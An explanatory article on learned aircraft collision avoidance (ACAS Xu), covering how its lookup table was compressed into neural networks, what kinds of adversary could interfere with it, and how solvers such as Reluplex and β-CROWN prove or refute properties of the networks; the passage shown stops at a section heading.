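# Adversarial attacks on learned aircraft collision avoidance and the verification of neural controllers

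## Collision avoidance by lookup table and by neural network

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, in the last minute or so before a possible collision, orders a manoeuvre to prevent it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the final layer of protection, behind airspace design, flight planning and air traffic control, and independent of them. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, the aircraft it must avoid is the intruder, and the manoeuvre the system orders is the advisory.

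Since 2016 researchers have tried storing the decision logic of one such system, ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft, in small neural networks. A neural network is a function with thousands of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. It has no hand-written rules that an engineer could check line by line. This raises the questions of whether anyone can prove that the network never orders a dangerous manoeuvre, and whether anyone can find an adversarial input, meaning one that makes the network give a wrong output. The networks from an early ACAS Xu prototype became the standard test case for proofs about neural controllers because they are small and public, and everyone agrees on what failure means for them.

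### From rules to a table of scores

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, which follows hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft's flight paths as straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below set thresholds, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react, and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then tells the pilot to make the mildest manoeuvre in that direction that still gives enough separation. In simulation studies that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS II reduced collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews responded.

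The main problem with TCAS II is that it is hard to update. Its designers assumed the traffic and aircraft of the 1990s, and it now alerts too often around busy airports. Changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict, so even small revisions need long analysis. In the early 2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to support a successor, ACAS X, which replaces the rules with a lookup table that stores a score for every advisory in every situation on a grid. The onboard software finds the current situation in the table and issues the advisory with the best score. Engineers revise the logic by computing a new table and loading it.

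ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems for different types of aircraft. ACAS Xa replaces TCAS II on airliners and issues climb and descent advisories. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, ACAS sXu for small unmanned aircraft, and ACAS Xr for helicopters and air taxis. Many of these aircraft cannot climb or descend as fast as an airliner, so the unmanned versions use gentler vertical manoeuvres and add turns. NASA flew an early version of ACAS Xu on its Ikhana drone in 2014. The neural networks replace only the turn logic.

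That logic has seven inputs. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) took the ranges below from the training of the networks.

| Input | Symbol | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from ownship to intruder | ρ | 0 to 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) |
| Direction to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | θ | −180° to 180° |
| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | ψ | −180° to 180° |
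| Ownship speed | v_own | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | v_int | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Time until loss of vertical separation | τ | nine values, 0 to 100 s |
| Previous advisory | a_prev | the five advisories |

The system can issue five advisories: clear of conflict, which asks for no manoeuvre; a weak turn to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second; and a strong turn to the left or right, at 3 degrees per second. The designers represented the vertical situation with a single variable, τ, because each extra variable multiplies the size of the table. If the two aircraft fly level at the same altitude, τ is zero and only horizontal distance can keep them apart.

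Collision avoidance systems are designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events are actual collisions. The definition lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point, but it was written for crewed aircraft, and some researchers have proposed smaller volumes for small drones.

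The scores come from dynamic programming over a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a problem in which someone must act repeatedly under uncertainty. The description has four parts. The states *s* are the situations, here every combination of the seven inputs on the grid. The actions *a* are the advisories. The transition probabilities *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) give the chance that advisory *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s′* one second later. The reward *R*(*s*, *a*) consists mostly of penalties: a large one for a near mid-air collision, and small ones for alerting at all, for strengthening an alert and for reversing a turn. From these a computer works out a score *Q* for each advisory in each situation, using the Bellman equation:

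$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the score of the best next advisory, averaged over everything that might happen next. The factor γ discounts later rewards and makes the calculation converge. The computation starts where no time is left and the outcome is known, then works backwards.

Invented numbers can show how one calculation balances safety against nuisance alerts. Suppose that a near mid-air collision scores −1, ordering a turn scores −0.01, and γ is 1. If the chance of a near mid-air collision is 10 per cent with a turn and 60 per cent without, the turn scores −0.11 and clear of conflict scores −0.60. The turn is the better advice, and −0.11 becomes the value used in scoring the situations that lead to this one. If the chances are instead 0.05 per cent with a turn and 0.1 per cent without,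 the turn scores −0.0105 and clear of conflict scores −0.001, so clear of conflict is the better advice.

In the model behind ACAS X, the intruder accelerates at random around a mean of zero and the pilot responds after a random delay. Averaging over these random behaviours produces a table that is optimal against an intruder indifferent to the ownship, but the table was not optimised against one trying to hit it.

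The tracker can never determine the situation in flight exactly, so it passes on a small set of possible situations, each with a weight. ACAS X picks the advisory with the best weighted average score, after applying adjustments called "online costs". Engineers can tune these adjustments without recomputing the table, for instance to block descents close to the ground.

### Two gigabytes into three megabytes

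For ACAS Xu's turn logic, dynamic programming produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes. The developers removed grid points where the scores varied smoothly, which shrank the table by a factor of 180. The remaining 120 million situations, with five scores each, still take more than 2 GB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) estimates that older certified avionics could hold less than 120 MB, and certifying newer computers is slow and expensive. Hardware has since improved, but the latest variants of one current flight management computer still have only 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

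Kyle Julian and colleagues first proposed replacing the table with a neural network in 2016. Their later paper compares the network with alternatives. A linear formula had errors about as large as the variation in the table's scores. Decision trees, which sort situations by a series of thresholds, gave a different advisory from the table in over 6 per cent of situations, even at 100 MB. A single network of about 600,000 parameters did so in 2 per cent and took 2.4 MB.

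Ordinary training minimises the squared error of each score, but the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised the network more heavily for scoring the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. With this penalty, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories 90 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 74 per cent under ordinary training.

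The single network was about fifty times slower than looking up the table, which is too slow for old processors that may have to handle thirty intruders within a second. So the team used 45 networks instead, one for each pairing of the five previous advisories with nine values of τ: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. Each network needs only five inputs (the distance, the two angles and the two speeds) because the choice of network already fixes the previous advisory and τ.

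These are the ACAS Xu networks, and the public set is described in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one of the first proof tools for neural networks. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units, and five outputs. Each hidden unit, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), multiplies the values from the layer before by weights, adds them up along with a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each network has 13,305 parameters, and all 45 together have just under 600,000, about as many as the single large network had. They run faster than the single network because only a small part of the whole has to run for any one situation. The 2018 paper describes a slightly different set with 45 units per layer, so its simulation results do not strictly apply to the networks that everyone else has studied.

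Scoring conventions differ, which causes confusion. In the public networks the scores are costs, so the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Julian and colleagues describe the same kind of table using values, as in the Bellman equation above, where the highest score is best.

Over 10 million simulated encounters, the table had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.472 per 10,000. The first array of 45 networks had a rate of 1.846, a quarter higher, although its advisories looked much like the table's. This was partly because the table adds an abrupt penalty to the score for clear of conflict when the ownship is already turning and the straight-line paths would still pass within 4,000 ft of each other. A network is a continuous function, so it smooths out the jump. The team removed the penalty from the training data and added it back afterwards in ordinary code, then retrained the networks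 to account for the online costs. The rate fell to 1.451, while reversals of a turn rose from 2.7 to 3.1 per cent.

Julian and colleagues reasonably conclude that the final networks perform as well as the table. There is little evidence that they perform better, since the gap is about 20 events out of nearly 1,500 if every encounter is counted equally. The failure of the first array is more informative. Small disagreements with the table can make the system much less safe if they occur in the wrong places, and the percentage of matching advisories does not measure this. After the repair, the controller in those simulations was a network plus some surrounding code.

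Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, released two simplified systems that anyone can rebuild, including the tables. HorizontalCAS, or HCAS, issues the same five kinds of advisory as ACAS Xu's turn logic but fixes the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s. Forty networks with three inputs each replace its table of 21.8 million situations. VerticalCAS, or VCAS, chooses among nine vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 ft per minute or more". Its nine networks take up 103 KB, compared with 1.22 GB for the table, and give the same advisory as the table 94.9 per cent of the time. The networks also assume that the intruder is in level flight, which removes one input. Christensen and colleagues put the state spaces of the full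 standards at up to four orders of magnitude larger than the HCAS and VCAS tables.

### What flies and what researchers study

The published standard for ACAS Xu contains no neural network. RTCA (2020), the US body that writes such standards with industry, issued it as DO-386 in December 2020. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the same standard as ED-275, and *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020) sets out the algorithms for tracking intruders and choosing advisories. The logic is table-based. Katz and colleagues explain that manufacturers receive the ACAS X logic as a table of costs and code in the programming language Julia, and they mention compression by neural network only as something that recent work has explored. In February 2026 the FAA (2026) used DO-386 in TSO-C211a, an order on detect-and-avoid equipment that gives manufacturers a route to approval.

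No manufacturer appears to have announced a fielded product that uses a learned version. L3Harris (2021) advertises ACAS Xu for larger military drones on its T3CAS unit and states that it meets DO-386. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* reports that the company finished a round of FAA flight tests in 2026 with a system it built around the FAA's ACAS X. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system* describes a drone system, also in flight testing, that uses the FAA's algorithms. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still treated compressing the table with a network as a proposal on its way to certification. They work on Safety Nets, which pair a network with stored table entries for the cases the network gets wrong.

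Even the lookup-table system, ACAS Xa, has been slow to reach aircraft. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, told an FAA workshop in September 2023 that nobody had yet applied for approval, more than three years after the FAA had opened a route to it.

ACAS Xu still consists of lookup tables, though readers could easily think otherwise. The software company MathWorks uses the 45 networks as a worked example for its proof tools, and its *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* says that "originally, ACAS Xu consisted of a set of lookup tables". A researcher who finds a collision in the networks has found a fault in a research artefact made from an early prototype, and a proof that the networks are safe in some respect does not apply to the equipment on sale. The method does carry over, as does what researchers learn from it about how this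 kind of controller fails.

### One decision and a whole encounter

Researchers have proved two very different kinds of statements about these networks, and mistaking one kind for the other causes much confusion in the field.

A single-decision property concerns one run of the network and has the form "for every input in set *X*, the output lies in set *Y*". Bak and Tran quote a typical one, that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the network will output a turn command. Researchers call such properties open-loop. Checking them requires only the network's weights, not a model of how aircraft move.

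Whole-encounter safety, called closed-loop safety in the literature, is the claim that the controller and aircraft together never reach a near mid-air collision from any permitted starting situation. Each second the controller issues an advisory, the ownship turns, the intruder moves, and the new geometry becomes the next input. The advisory also determines which of the 45 networks runs next. A proof has to cover every path this loop can take, so it needs assumptions about how sharply the ownship turns, how quickly it obeys, what the intruder may do and how large the sensor errors may be.

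A network can satisfy a property about single decisions without keeping the encounter safe. The property about an oncoming intruder requires the network to order a turn every second. A network that alternated between hard left and hard right turns would meet that requirement but could still fly the ownship almost straight into the other aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer call these properties sanity checks, which seems right.

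A network can also violate a reasonable property without endangering anyone, for example by ordering a needless turn for an intruder miles away. Even the ideal table would fail some plausible properties. Julian and colleagues suggest proving that the network always alerts when an intruder is nearby. Yet in a simplified vertical example from Katz and colleagues, the optimal policy issues no alert when the intruder is so close that neither a climb nor a descent can help, because an alert would incur a penalty without reducing the risk of collision. Someone therefore has to judge which properties matter, since mathematics alone does not determine this.

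Results about whole encounters depend on their assumptions. Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, immediate compliance with advisories, ideal turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A collision under these favorable assumptions shows that the controller fails even in an easy case, but a proof of safety under them does not cover harder cases, such as an intruder that turns.

### What an opponent might control

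In this literature, "adversarial" describes opponents with several quite different powers. Sensors detect the intruder, a tracker combines their readings over time to estimate its position and motion, the software turns that estimate into the seven inputs, and the network or table returns a score for each advisory. An opponent might interfere at different points in this process.

Many experiments assume that the attacker can change the controller's inputs directly. The experimenter shifts the distance or an angle slightly just before the network runs and looks for a shift that changes the advisory. This setting is the easiest to study mathematically, but it is the least plausible in flight because an attacker would need access to the avionics, or enough influence over the sensors to move the tracker's estimate by the right amount at the right moment. The experiments are still informative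 about accidental error, since ordinary sensor noise shifts the same inputs.

An attacker needs much less access to control the intruder's flight path. A hostile pilot or drone operator needs only an aircraft, and the controller's inputs remain accurate. The attacker is limited by how fast the intruder can fly and how tightly it can turn. HCAS, for example, allows for an intruder that turns at up to 1 degree per second. A proof that assumes such a limit does not cover an intruder that exceeds it, and the table was in any case optimised for random motion.

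Collision avoidance systems learn about other traffic mainly by radio. The ownship interrogates the intruder's transponder, a device that replies with identity and altitude, and calculates the distance from the time the reply takes. Aircraft also broadcast their satellite-derived positions through ADS-B. Katz and colleagues note that the software must check an ADS-B report by transponder interrogation before using it for collision avoidance, which makes it harder to deceive the system with a false broadcast. Two equipped aircraft also exchange radio messages such as "do not turn left" to coordinate their manoeuvres.

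Gliders, ultralights and other small aircraft may carry no transponder. An unmanned aircraft needs radar or a visible-light or infrared camera to detect them. An opponent who can change what the camera sees, or how the intruder looks, attacks the image-recognition software, which is often a much larger neural network than any of the 45 collision avoidance networks. The collision avoidance logic then works correctly on a wrong position, or receives no position at all.

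## How a solver proves a property of a neural network

A solver proves a single-decision property from the network's weights, which is possible because a ReLU network has a simple structure. Running the network on examples cannot prove the property, because the property covers every input in a continuous range. Trying 1,000 values for each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs would take 10¹⁵ runs and still leave gaps between the grid points.

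### Piecewise linear functions

A ReLU computes max(0, *x*). It is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. The function is linear in each case, so the only complication is the change in slope at zero.

If every hidden unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network reduces to a linear formula, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. That formula holds in one region of the input space, and a different one applies in the next region, where some unit has switched state. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with a graph made of flat pieces joined at their edges. The 300 hidden units of an ACAS Xu network allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but the great majority can never occur because the network has only five inputs.

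A much smaller network is enough to show how the methods differ. It has one input *x* between −1 and 1, and two hidden units that both receive *x*. The output subtracts one from the other:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

The property to prove is that *z* never exceeds 0.25. A person can easily see that *z* is always 0, but most methods process the units one at a time and don't detect that two of them are copies. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree in real networks, because the units in a layer share inputs and the next layer adds and subtracts their outputs.

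### The verification query

A solver looks for a violation. For a network *N*, a range from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ for each input, and a set of linear inequalities *A y* ≤ *b* that describe the bad outputs, the query is:

$$\text{Is there an } x \text{ with } l_i \le x_i \le u_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } A\,N(x) \le b\,?$$

If the answer is yes, the solver returns SAT (satisfiable) and the input it found, which is a counterexample. If the answer is no, it returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable), and the property holds for every input in the box.

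An ACAS Xu network chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The property that it never outputs clear of conflict in some box of situations is therefore violated if, somewhere in the box, the score for clear of conflict is no higher than any of the other four. A single query combines those four inequalities. The property that the network always outputs a strong right turn needs four queries, one for each other advisory that might score at least as low.

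The same question can be written as an optimisation problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, define a margin *f*(*x*) that is positive when the property holds and look for its minimum over the box. The exact minimum shows whether the property holds, but a solver often doesn't need to find it. If the solver can show that *f* never falls below some positive number, it has proved the property, even if the true minimum is much higher. In the small example, it is enough to prove any upper limit on *z* of 0.25 or less.

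Solvers differ in soundness and completeness. A sound solver never reports a false property as proved, and a complete solver always reaches an answer if given enough time.

### Why the problem is hard

*Reluplex* argued that the query is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a quick method for solving any one of them would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP.

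The argument turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The task is to find values that make every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause with entries *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃:

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

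Each clause has the value 1 if at least one of its entries is true and 0 if none is. The negation of *q* is 1 − *q*. A final unit adds up the clause values, and its output can reach the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies them all. A solver that could always answer the network query quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but a box also allows every value in between. The original construction added a small group of units to exclude those values. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that these units did not exclude any of them, and replaced the units with a pair of ReLUs that compute |*x* − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1.

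Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that a computer can check a solution quickly. The original proof used the counterexample as the solution to check, but didn't show that its numbers can always be short enough to write down. They instead used the list of active and inactive ReLUs. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear and the query becomes a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore lies in choosing which ReLUs are active, and a computer can solve the query in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded.

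Restricting the network's shape does not make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange proved that it stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete for deep networks only four units wide. These results assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. The problem can be harder for quantised networks, which store their numbers in a few bits. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a proof that checking quantised networks against bit-level specifications is PSPACE-hard, and therefore at least as hard as any problem in NP.

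NP-completeness does not mean that a problem needs exponential time, since an AI model at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the conjecture that 3-SAT needs it) in October 2026 with a proof that a computer checked step by step. The new algorithm is purely theoretical, as Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* explains, so it does not change practical solvers. A worst-case result also does not determine how hard any particular network of 300 units will be to verify.

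### Reluplex: repair first, split later

The simplest complete method is to try every combination of unit states and solve a linear program for each, which can require 2ⁿ programs for *n* units. Reluplex avoids most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a provisional value that satisfies the equations, then repairs the variables that lie outside their permitted ranges, one at a time. It stops when every variable is within its range or when it can show that some variable cannot be brought within its range.

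Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation, just as simplex allows a variable to be out of bounds.

*Reluplex* illustrates this with a network whose two hidden units receive *x* and −*x* and whose output adds them, so that the output is |*x*|. The query is whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The search goes as follows:

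1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output no longer equals the sum of the two hidden units, so the solver raises the first unit's outgoing value to 0.5.
3. That unit now has 0 going in and 0.5 coming out, which no ReLU can do. The solver raises the incoming value to 0.5.
4. The incoming value must equal *x*, so *x* becomes 0.5.
5. The second unit must receive −*x*, so its incoming value becomes −0.5. Its outgoing value is already 0, as it should be.

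Everything now fits, and *x* = 0.5 answers the query. The solver never had to consider whether either unit was active.

Repairs can also repeat without making progress. The implementation counted the repairs to each unit and split on a unit only when its count reached five. A split creates two problems, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. Fixing the unit's state narrows the ranges of other variables, which often settles the state of further units. The developers often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the units settled all the others. The solver also traces contradictions to the splits that caused them. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but stems from the fifth, the solver can undo the last three at once.

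In the subtraction example, Reluplex would search for an *x* with *z* above 0.25. Repairs cannot succeed, so it eventually splits on the first unit. If that unit is active, *x* is at least 0, and the equations make the second unit active too. Both units then output *x*, so *z* is 0, which contradicts the requirement that *z* exceed 0.25. The inactive branch fails in the same way, which proves the property.

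Delaying the splits made Reluplex much faster than general-purpose solvers. In a test of eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex answered all of them, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three within four hours.

### Proof by bounds

Other methods start by calculating bounds on the output instead of searching. The one that needs the least computation uses interval arithmetic. It takes the range of each input and works forward through the layers, computing the lowest and highest values each unit could take if every value feeding it were at whichever end of its range gives that extreme.

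In the example, *x* lies in [−1, 1], so each ReLU lies in [0, 1]. The largest possible difference between two values in that range is 1 − 0, so interval arithmetic concludes that *z* is at most 1. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property. For *z* to reach 1, *x* would have to be 1 in the first unit and at most 0 in the second, which is impossible because both units depend on the same *x*. Interval arithmetic misses this because it tracks only the range of each unit.

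Linear relaxation keeps the link to *x*, but loosens the ReLU. Suppose that a unit's input *x* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive. Its output *y* then satisfies three inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(x-l)$$

On a graph, these constraints enclose a triangle whose two lower sides are the bent line of the ReLU. Later work traces this triangle relaxation to *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). If the bounds *l* and *u* have the same sign, the unit stays on one side of the kink and needs no relaxation. Replacing each of the other units with its triangle turns the whole query into a linear program.

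In the example *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, so the upper side of the triangle is *y* ≤ ½(*x* + 1). To make *z* as large as possible, the linear program puts the first unit on the upper side of its triangle and the second on the lower sides:

$$z \le \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1) - \max(0, x)$$

The right-hand side is largest at *x* = 0, where it equals 0.5. This bound is half the interval bound but still twice what is required for the proof. Both units now share one value of *x*, but at *x* = 0 the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5. The program can therefore set one unit's output to 0.5 and the other's to 0, although two real ReLUs with the same input would give the same output. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) identifies this as a general weakness of relaxing units one by one, because it drops the dependencies between them. Some methods relax small groups of units together. In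 this example, that would keep the two outputs equal and give a bound of 0, but it would take more computation.

Linear programs are slow to solve in large numbers, and hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). A method called CROWN replaces the program with direct calculation. It encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines, the upper side of the triangle and a lower line *y* ≥ α*x*, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. It then works backwards from the output, substituting one line or the other for each unit according to the sign of its weight, until it has a linear bound in terms of the inputs alone. In the example this gives:

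$$z \le \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1) - \alpha x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \alpha\right)x$$

The largest value over the box is ½ + |½ − α|. This bound is 1 when α is 0 or 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic, and falls to 0.5 when α is ½, which is as good as the linear program.

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tuned these slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method like the one used to train networks. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early leaves the bound looser but still valid. In deeper networks, the tuned bounds can be tighter than those from the usual linear program. That program holds the ranges *l* and *u* of the hidden units fixed, whereas changing the slopes in early layers also tightens the ranges in later ones. Xu and colleagues report that the calculation is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving the program.

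### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a solver can split the problem into parts and bound each one. It discards the parts it has proved and splits the others again. It stops when no parts remain or when it finds a counterexample. This is branch and bound, an old technique from optimisation, and *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) shows that Reluplex is a special case of it.

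In the example, the natural cut is at *x* = 0. If *x* is positive or zero, both units are active and *z* = *x* − *x* = 0. If *x* is negative, both are inactive and *z* = 0 − 0 = 0. The bound is 0 in each half, which proves that *z* never exceeds 0.25. The linear bounds are exact because both units are linear in each half, so neither needs to be relaxed.

Interval arithmetic would need more cuts. On the half where *x* runs from 0 to 1, it still puts both outputs in [0, 1] and gives a maximum difference of 1. A piece from *a* to *b* on that side gives a bound of *b* − *a*, so the solver must keep cutting until the pieces are no wider than 0.25. Four such pieces and the negative half complete the proof. With a stricter property, *z* ≤ 0, the interval method would never finish even though the property is true, because every piece on the positive side has some width and so a bound above 0.

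Cutting the input range is practical for the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so most solvers for image networks, which have thousands of inputs, split on the state of a hidden unit instead.

Splitting on units can create cases that no input satisfies, and simple bound propagation can fail to detect them. Suppose that a solver splits the two units in the example separately and reaches the case where the first is active and the second inactive. No *x* is both at least 0 and below 0, so the case is empty. Simple bound propagation only replaces the active unit by *x* and the inactive one by 0, then computes the maximum of *z* = *x* over the original box, which is 1. No unit remains to split. Xu and colleagues proved that this defect makes the combination of CROWN-style bounds and unit splits incomplete,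 although earlier work had usually assumed that branch and bound was complete. They restored completeness by calling a linear-programming solver when bound propagation could make no further progress.

Wang and colleagues removed the need for that solver with a method called β-CROWN, which builds the conditions of each split into the bound. In the impossible case above, the second unit's state requires *x* < 0, so −*x* is positive. Adding β times −*x*, for any β of at least 0, can only increase the expression:

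$$z = x \;\le\; x - \beta x = (1-\beta)\,x$$

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 0 and the case is proved. The solver uses gradient steps to tune the β values and the slopes together, and again every permitted value gives a valid bound. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these bounds is sound and complete.

The calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can bound hundreds of subproblems at once. Wang and colleagues compared their solver, β-CROWN, with BaBSR, an older solver based on linear programming, on 100 robustness queries about a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour per query. BaBSR examined about 1,000 subproblems per query, took an average of 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36 per cent of the queries. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 per query, took an average of 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3 per cent. The times for BaBSR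 come from its developers' own report, so different hardware may explain some of the gap. Even so, the main gain came from checking far more subproblems, each in very little time.

α,β-CROWN, the tool that grew out of this work, placed first in the annual competition for such solvers in July 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It now also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation. For smaller networks it can switch to mixed-integer programming, which represents each unit's state as a variable that must be 0 or 1. Its 2025 version added a step that removes already proved parts of a subproblem before splitting it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this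 step cut the problem size and the running time by more than half on one set of control problems. The solver vibecheck, which combines several of the same methods, placed second in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

### Which methods are sound and complete

The table assumes exact arithmetic and a correct program; rounding errors and software bugs can undermine both guarantees.

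| Method | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Yes | No |
| Triangle relaxation with a linear program | Yes | No |
| CROWN bounds with tuned slopes | Yes | No |
| Interval bounds, splitting the inputs | Yes | Yes, unless the worst case lies exactly on the limit |
| CROWN bounds, splitting the units | Yes | No |
| β-CROWN bounds, splitting the units | Yes | Yes |
| Reluplex | Yes | Yes |

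Some competition tools give up one of these guarantees on purpose. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN bounds with and without tuned slopes, and reports "unknown" if neither settles the query. It never splits the query into subproblems. Its developer entered it partly to show which benchmarks have become too easy. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and can report a property as proved when the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, since the worst input may lie between the samples. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, has an optional statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

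Time is the practical limit on a complete solver. Wang and colleagues took a digit-recognition network with five layers of 100 units and tried to prove, for each of 1,000 images, that no small change would alter the network's answer. CROWN bounds alone gave a proof for 16 per cent of the images, in under a second each. β-CROWN with splitting, helped by a mixed-integer solver, reached 69.9 per cent at an average of 102 seconds. An attack that searched for harmful changes showed that the true share was at most 84.2 per cent. For the remaining 14 per cent, the solver found no proof and the attack found no counterexample, although a complete method would have decided all of them given enough time.

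## Properties proved and refuted for the ACAS Xu networks

The developers of Reluplex wrote ten single-decision properties for the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, and solver developers still test their tools on them. The annual solver competition, VNN-COMP, checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, for a total of 186 queries. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 solvers proved 139 of these and refuted 47. The split by property below comes from the competition's list of individual results, which is ordered by property and network. The networks give higher scores to worse advisories.

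| Property | Situation | Required output | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower than the ownship | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict does not have the worst score | 6 | 39 |
| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead and flying towards the ownship | Not clear of conflict | 42 | 3 |
| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead and flying away, but more slowly than the ownship | Not clear of conflict | 42 | 3 |
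| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right turn | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation | No strong turn | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left turn | 1 | 0 |
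| 10 | Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left | Clear of conflict | 1 | 0 |

These descriptions are much broader than the boxes of inputs that the solvers check. Properties 1 and 2 share a box in which the intruder is at least 55,948 ft away (about nine nautical miles) and flies at no more than 60 ft/s, while the ownship flies at at least 1,145 ft/s. The intruder may be in any direction and on any heading. This box covers about 1/5,000 of the networks' input space.

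The box for property 3 is far smaller. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and on a heading between 177.6 and 180 degrees from the ownship's. The ownship flies at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more. These limits leave about one part in 40 million of the input space. They cover only one side of head-on, so an intruder with a relative heading of −179 degrees is outside the box, though a pilot would see no difference between that and 179 degrees.

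Property 6 covers distant traffic only when the intruder's heading is within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite the ownship's. Within that limit, it allows any speeds, any distance from 12,000 ft upwards, and any intruder position at least 40 degrees off the nose.

### From days to seconds

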